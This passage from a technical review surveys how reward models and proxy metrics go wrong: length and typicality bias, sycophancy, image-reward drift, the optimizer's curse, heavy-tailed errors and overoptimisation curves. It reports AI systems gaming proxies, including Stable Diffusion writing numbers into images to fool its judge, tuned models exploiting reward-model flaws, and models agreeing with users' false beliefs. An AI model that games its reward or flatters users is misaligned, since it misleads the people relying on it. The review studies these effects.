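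To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response with the higher log-probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. Matching on correctness rules out accuracy as the explanation, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness.

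In a second test with five base models and four preference datasets, the base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because good writing may be both preferred and more probable, and because GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

*Verbalized Sampling* also estimates $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, although the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals a coefficient of 0.0057 on the total. With $\lambda=0.1$, the power is then 1.057 instead of 6.7, and an answer that was twice as likely as the other becomes only 2.08 times as likely. The large powers could still apply to answers of one or two tokens, such as the name of a US state, but HelpSteer's longer responses are poor evidence for that.

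Length may also have inflated the estimate, since the researchers report no control for it. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that longer responses have a higher log-probability per token, because later tokens are easier to predict. That result comes from reasoning data. If it also holds in HelpSteer, part of $\alpha$ could reflect a preference for long answers.

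Models can lose much of their diversity before preference tuning begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with a copy released after every stage of training. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. One line of models lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and no preference data are involved. Preference tuning then removed only another 4%. A second line lost 38% during supervised fine-tuning and 23% during preference tuning.

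Two other language models wrote the examples for the first line. Their own preference tuning may have made their output less varied, so typicality bias could still have played an indirect part. Some of the drop in diversity was also harmless, because it came from losing incorrect answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers.

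Other results conflict. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are too diverse on some datasets. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which can favour a single answer even when the judge is unbiased. Typicality bias therefore plausibly contributes to mode collapse, but the evidence doesn't establish it as the main cause.

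Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt, so that the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes. On a diversity scale from 0 to 100, this raised the average for jokes from 30.0 to 62.5, but asking for a list without probabilities gave 58.8. For stories, the prompt with probabilities raised the score from 22.2 to 34.7, and the list without them reached 29.6. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as asking for all possible answers at once, or worse. Tuned models can evidently still produce many answers that they rarely give, but this doesn't show what made those answers rare.

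### Length bias

People tend to give longer answers higher ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared ratings of answers to the same prompt, adjusting for the model that wrote each answer and the position in which it appeared. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, the strongest association of any feature measured. Longer answers may contain more useful information, but *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred clinical answers were longer without being correspondingly safer.

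A reward model can, however, disagree with its raters. The one examined in *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) ranked 26% of the pairs in its own training data the opposite way from the human raters. A separate language model agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as they did both before and after training on them, but on only 34% of the pairs it ranked the opposite way both times. Some of the human labels in that second group may have been mistakes, or the two models may share an error. Either way, finding out whether a reward model has a length bias requires testing the reward model itself.

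Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models for length bias while holding correctness fixed. For each school mathematics problem, they used a language model to produce a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a verbose version of the correct answer. The original correct answers averaged 171 words and the verbose versions 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the verbose version.

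All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. The oldest did no better than chance when the correct answer was ordinary, but usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Length bias is therefore systematic across questions within each reward model, but its direction differs between models.

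To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal representation $h$, the list of numbers from which it computes the reward. They took the average difference in $h$ between verbose and concise correct answers, scaled it to a direction $p$ of length 1, and removed that direction from every answer:

$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

On a separate benchmark, correcting for length bias reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in the oldest reward model. The five models' average accuracy in ranking answers fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias had not been lowering accuracy much on that task.

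A correction can reduce a reward model's bias across a whole dataset without reducing it among answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested an earlier method that estimates how reward changes with length across a dataset and subtracts the trend. On a set of general instructions, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. Pooling combines differences between answers to the same prompt with differences between prompts, some of which call for longer answers. Only the differences within a prompt affect which answer a tuned model learns to give.

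Penalising length directly can make a model less accurate and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter model, subtracting up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four seeds and kept the reward model and training prompts the same. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change.

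Tuning without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think it discouraged hedging, which takes up words. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. A simpler explanation for the loss of factual accuracy might be that a small model has less room to work out an answer in fewer tokens.

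Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or went too far. This holds even if the correct reward for every answer is known, because the same corrected reward model can improve one base model and harm another. The only way to find out is to tune a model or select answers with the corrected reward, then measure other features of the outputs, such as confidence. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough to show that its correction had removed the bias without shifting it or going too far.

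### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. A reward model that favours agreement might be unable to identify the right answer, so Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which each reward model gave the correct option the highest reward when the user made no suggestion. When they added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, the reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The newer models generally did better than the oldest, but one of them still agreed with the user 58% of the time.

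The correction that worked for length did not work for agreement. Removing the direction for agreement from the internal representation reduced harmful agreement, but it also reduced helpful agreement or had other drawbacks. This makes sense because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how such a reward changes the generator. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is tuning with a reward learned from human choices.) On a prompt that contains a false belief, tuning multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

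$$R=\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\lambda}\mid\text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\lambda}\mid\text{corrects}]},$$

where both averages are over the base model's answers. When $\lambda$ is large, $R$ is above 1 if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When $\lambda$ is small, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing answers get 0 and 5% get 2. Corrections are far better on average, and with $\lambda=1$ tuning halves the odds of agreement. With $\lambda=0.1$ it raises them about 1,100 times.

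To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests or insists on something false and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. This comparison alone is less tightly controlled than Fein and colleagues', because the instructions used to produce the two kinds of answer may have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user.

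A second experiment addresses that limitation. The researchers sorted the prompts by whether agreeing answers had a higher average reward than other answers. For each prompt, they then drew answers from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of draws grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had the higher average reward and less common on the others. The model generating the answers stayed the same, so the reward model must have caused the change.

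Shapira and colleagues derive a correction from the same formula. Whenever $R$ is above 1, subtracting $\lambda\log R$ from the reward of every agreeing answer exactly cancels the increase. They prove that no other way of preventing the increase stays closer to the ordinary tuned model in KL divergence, but they have not tested the correction in training. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and tuning could exploit the detector's mistakes. They cite an earlier experiment in which a cruder agreement penalty reduced sycophancy in selected answers.

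It may not be possible to correct for length and sycophancy separately. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjustment for model and prompt, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty might therefore encourage agreement, although sycophancy did not change significantly when they tested one.

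### Image metrics and image rewards

Automatic metrics for images have biases of their own, and developers who choose between models by a metric select for whatever it favours. The most common one, FID, relies on Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. For each image, researchers take 2,048 numbers, or features, from a layer just before the network's final classification. They compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features for a set of real images and a set of generated ones, and combine them into

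$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The two-peaked mixture from the section on likelihood and the single bell curve N(0, 10) fitted to it have the same mean and variance, so the distance between them would be zero even though their shapes differ.

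The choice of features also biases FID. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that the features are so close to the network's classification output that FID largely measures whether real and generated images receive the same mix of ImageNet labels. ImageNet has no category for human faces, so in portraits FID responds strongly to hats, ties and seat belts, which do have categories, and less to the face.

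"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" tested FID by keeping the generator unchanged and selecting among its images so that their labels matched those of the real photographs more closely. FID improved substantially, though the images were no better. The same distance changed far less when computed with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Using CLIP features reduces this bias but introduces whatever biases CLIP learned from its own data.

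Tuning an image model with a reward makes it more likely to exploit weaknesses in the model that judges its images. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) tuned Stable Diffusion to draw a given number of animals and used a vision-language model to check the result. Stable Diffusion learned to write something resembling the number into the picture, and the vision-language model accepted it.

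More recent systems use reward models trained on people's choices between images, and they drift mostly in style and variety. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning with one such reward model and no KL penalty made the images for a given prompt look much alike. With a suitable penalty, the images stayed varied and the rewards were similarly high, but training took longer.

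*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes drift towards oversaturated or unnaturally dark images. It attributes this drift to a step in the tuning method GRPO, which usually divides the differences in reward within a group of images by the group's standard deviation. Two images with rewards of 0.70 and 0.71 then have the same effect on training as two with 0.20 and 0.90, so a slightly higher reward for stronger colours can count as much as a real difference in quality. Wang and colleagues replaced each image's reward with the share of pairwise comparisons it wins, which made training more stable. But a judge that always picks the more saturated of two images would still favour saturation.

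### A control experiment with molecules

Drug design research offers an unusually clear way to trace the source of a scoring model's error. Chemists use predictors trained on laboratory measurements to estimate whether a molecule will act on a given protein, and a generator can search for molecules with high predicted activity. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) split the known molecules for each protein in half and trained three predictors.

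| Predictor | Training data | Random seed | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | First half | First | Guides the generator |
| Seed control | First half | Different | Rescores the results |
| Data control | Second half | Different | Rescores the results |

If the optimised predictor scores the generated molecules higher than the seed control does, the difference is specific to one training run. If the data control scores them lower still, that further difference is specific to the first half of the data. For example, if the average score is 0.9 from the optimised predictor, 0.8 from the seed control and 0.5 from the data control, then 0.1 of the apparent activity comes from the training run and 0.3 from the data. Retraining with new seeds and averaging the scores would remove only the 0.1.

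In the experiments, the optimised score rose well above the control scores as the search went on, so the generator was partly fitting peculiarities of the predictor it was optimised against. The controls can't detect errors that all three predictors share. Both halves of the data came from the same collection of published measurements, so if chemists had tested only certain families of molecules, all three predictors would be equally unreliable on the rest.

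In the same study, Renz and colleagues also showed a flaw in metrics that measure how well a generator imitates its training data. They built a trivial generator that inserts one carbon atom into a training molecule. It scored close to perfectly on several standard metrics because its molecules are valid, nearly all new and statistically very similar to the training set, but it is useless for finding drugs.

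*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) changed the interpretation of the main experiment by finding that the predictors had disagreed before the search began. Molecules in the original data that scored highly on the optimised predictor also scored lower on the controls. When the predictors agreed better on the original molecules, the generators produced molecules that scored highly on every predictor. A gap between the optimised score and the control scores therefore doesn't prove that a generator has exploited a flaw in its predictor, because selecting existing molecules by their score on one predictor can produce the same gap.

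## How selecting the best-scoring output turns random error into systematic error

In the drug experiments, molecules that scored highly on one predictor tended to score lower on the others, even before any search began. The same happens with any noisy estimates, even ones that are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect that estimate to be too high.

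In a simple case, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each option's value has an independent error drawn from N(0, 1). Any single estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

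$$\hat v_w-v_w\;\ge\;\hat v_w-v_b\;\ge\;\hat v_b-v_b.$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $w$. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the error in the winning estimate averages zero or more.

The overestimate shrinks when the options differ clearly in value. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this after a reader found an error in their simulation.) The overestimate also shrinks when the estimates have errors in common. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and selection adds no further error.

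The curse affects the estimate more than the decision. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the person choosing expects too much from their decisions but isn't making bad ones. The *winner's curse* in auctions is similar. When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the costs.

### The best of 100 outputs

Builders using *best-of-K* draw K outputs from a model and keep the one a judge rates highest. Suppose K is 100, each output's quality is a draw from N(0, 1), and the judge's rating is that quality plus an independent error, also from N(0, 1). The highest of 100 draws from N(0, 1) averages 2.51. Ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the highest rating averages $2.51\sqrt2$, or about 3.55.

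For bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality of an output with rating $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid r]=r\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's quality averages about 1.77, and error accounts for the other 1.77 of its average rating. The best of the 100 outputs has an average quality of 2.51, but the judge often rates another output higher.

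The judge's error averages zero on a random output but 1.77 on the winner, and averaging over thousands of repetitions of the procedure would not remove it. By the definition used earlier, selection has made a random error systematic over draws of outputs and ratings. A second judge with independent errors would reveal the problem by giving the winners a lower average rating of 1.77.

Selection still helped a great deal, since a random output has an average quality of zero. Selecting with the noisy judge gave 71% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have given, and drawing more outputs would raise quality further.

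Smith and Winkler propose correcting the overestimate by combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth. In this example, that means halving every rating, which removes the overestimate without changing the winner. The winner can change if some ratings are noisier than others. A rating of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while a rating of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks only to 1. Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know which distributions to assume.

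### When more selection makes things worse

People usually cite Goodhart's law to warn of something worse than disappointing results. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the adage its familiar wording. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

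A judge that is usually right but occasionally very wrong can produce the harmful kind of error. Suppose a judge rates 999 of every 1,000 outputs exactly right but adds 10 to the rating of the other one, regardless of its quality. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.32, compared with 1 for the judge above. The table shows the average quality of the output each judge rates highest.

| Outputs drawn | Perfect judge | Bell-curve error | Rare large error |
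|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

With 100 outputs, the judge with rare errors is better. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one output gets the bonus, and that output is almost certainly selected. With 10,000, about ten outputs get the bonus and the judge picks the best of those, so the quality of the selected output starts to recover.

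How quality changes as optimisation gets stronger depends on the kind of error in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. With bell-curve error, quality keeps rising, so strong optimisation doesn't lower quality for every imperfect proxy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues nevertheless cite the same analysis as proof that the decline is inevitable.

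### Light and heavy tails

Whether selection eventually fails depends largely on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal distributions are light-tailed, as are errors with a maximum size. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

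*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. It proves that if the two are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the model that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weight $\lambda$ goes to zero. When the error is heavy-tailed, some models have arbitrarily high proxy reward but are hardly any better than the base model. The KL penalty doesn't rule these models out, because their KL divergence from the base model can be arbitrarily small.

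If the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, a tuned model could copy the base model except that 1% of its answers have errors above 1,000. This raises the average reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If the errors are above a million instead, one such answer in 100,000 gives the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. If the error instead followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, raising its average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

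The theorem shows that such models exist, but tuning may not find them. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on the training process and that a reward with a maximum value prevents this particular failure. "Catastrophic" here means only that the tuned model is no better in quality than the base model.

The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts generated by a chatbot, rewards from the larger model (7 billion parameters) roughly followed a bell curve. Rewards on random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the base model, while its average reward would rise by about 0.02. This is some evidence that these reward models have light-tailed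 errors, but the researchers measured rewards rather than errors, and their search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring half of the result relies on the assumption that error is independent of quality, which is implausible for a learned reward model. Reward models are most accurate on outputs like those in their training data, and outputs that exploit a flaw in the model often have other faults. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate the assumption, and that intuitive ways of weakening it make the theorem false.

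Making a judge more accurate can make selection worse. Suppose quality follows N(0, 1) and the judge's error independently follows N(0, 4). The average quality of the selected output then grows without limit as selection gets stronger. Now suppose the judge makes no errors on outputs with quality above 1 or below −1 but is as noisy as before on the rest. The highest ratings will now mostly go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, because errors no longer raise the ratings of the best outputs. As selection gets stronger, average quality approaches 1.

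Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In one, quality and error are both bell curves, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Among outputs with a rating above a high threshold $m$, average quality is then about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

If quality varies more than error does, the average quality of the best-rated output always grows with the number of outputs, $m$. This case is called *benign* because quality keeps rising even though ratings become nearly useless for telling the top outputs apart. If error varies more, the expected change in quality per unit of rating can be negative. With quality variance $a=1$, error variance $b=4$ and covariance $c=-1.5$, it is −0.25, and the best-rated of 100 outputs has an average quality of −0.89, worse than a random choice. But in that case higher ratings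 go with lower quality among ordinary outputs too, so a builder could notice the problem before selecting anything. When quality and error are jointly normal, increasing $m$ can't raise average quality at first and lower it later.

In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors occur mainly on bad outputs. Selecting for a high rating then selects for low quality, and as the threshold $m$ rises, average quality falls toward its minimum of zero in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $b$ is now an exponent that is larger for lighter tails. With $b=3$, raising the threshold tenfold cuts average quality a hundredfold. Although heavy tails cause the problem, quality falls faster when the tail is lighter, because an error of a given size is then stronger evidence that the output is bad.

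El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average quality of the selected outputs falls without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the judge's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. Only the thickness of the error's tail changes with quality, so a builder who checked the judge's average error and typical error on good and bad outputs would miss the problem.

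They also derive a rough rule for when to stop. If the goal ranges from 0 to 1 and the error is independent and follows a power law, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal shouldn't be used to select more strictly than the top 49% of options. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. In the best-of-100 example, stricter selection always helps, even though the correlation is only 0.71. Builders therefore can't tell from correlation alone how strictly they can select with a proxy.

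### Low average error and bad outputs

Developers usually test a reward model on data like its training data, which may contain few of the outputs that matter most after tuning. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem by asking which data distributions are safe. A distribution is safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a good tuned model.

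In one example, a chatbot should refuse harmful requests. A harmful answer could take countless styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be almost absent from the training data. Because these styles are so rare, a reward model can wrongly give such an answer a high reward with almost no effect on its average error. Tuning the chatbot for high reward may then make such answers common.

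A reward model with a tiny average error can still cause a large systematic error. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the base model, the reward model overrates it by 1, and all other answers correctly get the same reward. The average error over the base model's answers is one millionth. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.05, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the tuned model gives it 99.8% of the time.

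Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough average error guarantees a good result, provided the data cover every possible output. But the allowed error is proportional to the probability of the rarest output in the data, so for text it is far too low to achieve. Adding data doesn't always help. If there are 100 bad styles that don't overlap, at least one must make up 1% or less of any dataset, so a reward model with an average error of 1% could be completely wrong about that style.

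This worst-case analysis shows that some reward model with low average error would lead to a bad result, but it does not estimate how likely training is to produce such a model. Neural networks often generalise well to unfamiliar styles, and real tuning may never come across a one-in-a-million answer.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive how much quality tuning loses for a given reward error. Let $n(y)$ be the proxy reward of an answer minus its true reward. The model that is optimal for the proxy is then a reweighted version of the one that is optimal for the true reward:

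$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{true}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n(y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Each answer's error therefore has the same exponential effect as the constant bonus $b$ in the section on reward models. If every answer has the same error, it cancels out.

They describe the loss as growing exponentially, but it can't do so forever if rewards have a limited range. Suppose the base model gives two answers equal probability, one is better by 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Overrating the worse answer by 0.2 lowers the average true reward by only 0.02. The loss rises to 0.13 for an error of 0.4, 0.36 for an error of 0.6, and 0.49 for an error of 1, and it can never exceed 0.5. Errors are therefore fairly harmless until they approach the true difference between the answers, when the loss starts to grow quickly. Averaging many reward models reduces only the part of the loss that comes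 from errors they don't share.

### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of how quality changes as a model is optimised against a learned reward. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model.

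The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{tuned}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-K, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using results for K up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for K up to 60,000. The formula for tuning fails very close to the starting point, where it implies that the gold reward rises infinitely steeply.

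Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, yet its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

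They compared the curves with a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. *Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which selection favours outputs whose scores are too high by chance. In the *extremal* kind, the link between measure and goal breaks down at unusual values. The *causal* kind arises when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, and the *adversarial* kind when other agents game the measure. Independent, normally distributed error can only slow the rise in gold reward, so the fall must have had another cause. Careless raters can't explain the fall, because every label matched the gold model's preference.

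The models were small and from the GPT-3 generation, but newer work has repeated the design at a larger scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-K reached for any K.

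Their theory treats answers as independent draws from a bell curve and the training data as comparisons between some of them, much like the best-of-100 example. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $B$ the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,B)}.$$

Beyond a divergence of about $\log M$, the data contain too little information to support further gains. Gains therefore grow very slowly with more data. Increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

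The peak rewards fitted this pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact formula for that proxy remains uncertain. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the pattern with human raters or by training a model on the reward.

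Reward and quality have also diverged in recent training runs. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an AI agent's training reward was near 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Its answers were well formatted and looked well grounded in sources. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose between steps 15 and 45 of training while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. If that were measured over whole answers, accuracy could have changed by at most about 6 percentage points, so the figure is probably an average per token. This ambiguity makes KL budgets from different papers hard to compare.

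Updating the reward model during training helps only for a while. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly retrained a reward model on an expert model's scores, and each time the tuned model over-optimised the new version within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also finds that repeated retraining brings shrinking gains, and that methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way.

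### Overfitting as the same effect

Ordinary training also selects for a high score on a proxy. Builders want low loss on new data, but they choose parameters by the loss on a finite training set. The model can then overfit, which means it fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein makes the same argument and suggests that remedies for overfitting, such as stopping training early or adding a penalty, could inspire remedies for Goodhart's law elsewhere.

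The optimizer's curse accounts for part of overfitting. Suppose 100 classifiers all guess at random on yes-or-no questions, and a researcher keeps the one that does best on a set of 100 questions. It will typically get about 62% of them right, but only 50% of new questions. Selection makes the score misleading without making the classifier worse. Overfitting in the full sense, where performance on new data declines, resembles the falling part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

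The comparison also gives some reason for optimism. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that very large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, which classical theory did not predict. In some experiments, the loss on new data falls, rises and then falls again. Strong optimisation of a training loss therefore doesn't always worsen performance on new data, though nobody has shown that the same is true of reward models.

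### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can fail under strong optimisation even without random error. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy measures only some of the features that matter, and every feature uses up limited resources. Maximising the proxy therefore drives all the unmeasured features to their lowest possible values, because any resources left in them could be used to raise the proxy instead.

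In Neth's example, the features are happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative. True value is $x+y$, and resources allow any combination with

$$2^x+2^y\le 20.$$

The best outcome has happiness and beauty at about 3.32 each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone, as a proxy for the total, gives 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Whether this does harm or good depends on the starting point. A society that starts with 3 of each falls from a total of 6 to 4.25, while one that starts with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25.

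Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition under which optimising a proxy eventually becomes harmful. Neth objects that their condition can hold even when optimising the proxy improves matters, and that it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. He replaces it with *Actual Balance*, which holds when some unmeasured feature is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they are now. A university department that counts publications meets the condition if papers of no significance, however many, would be worse than its present research.

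The argument applies only to the end of the process and gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that improving one feature always uses resources that could have gone to another, so it doesn't cover changes that improve several features at once. Sometimes the unmeasured feature is a poor use of resources, so maximising the proxy also maximises true value.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable AI system pursuing a fixed objective leads to catastrophe because it is so competent, whereas random or simple behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results, much as an intermediate value of K works best in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

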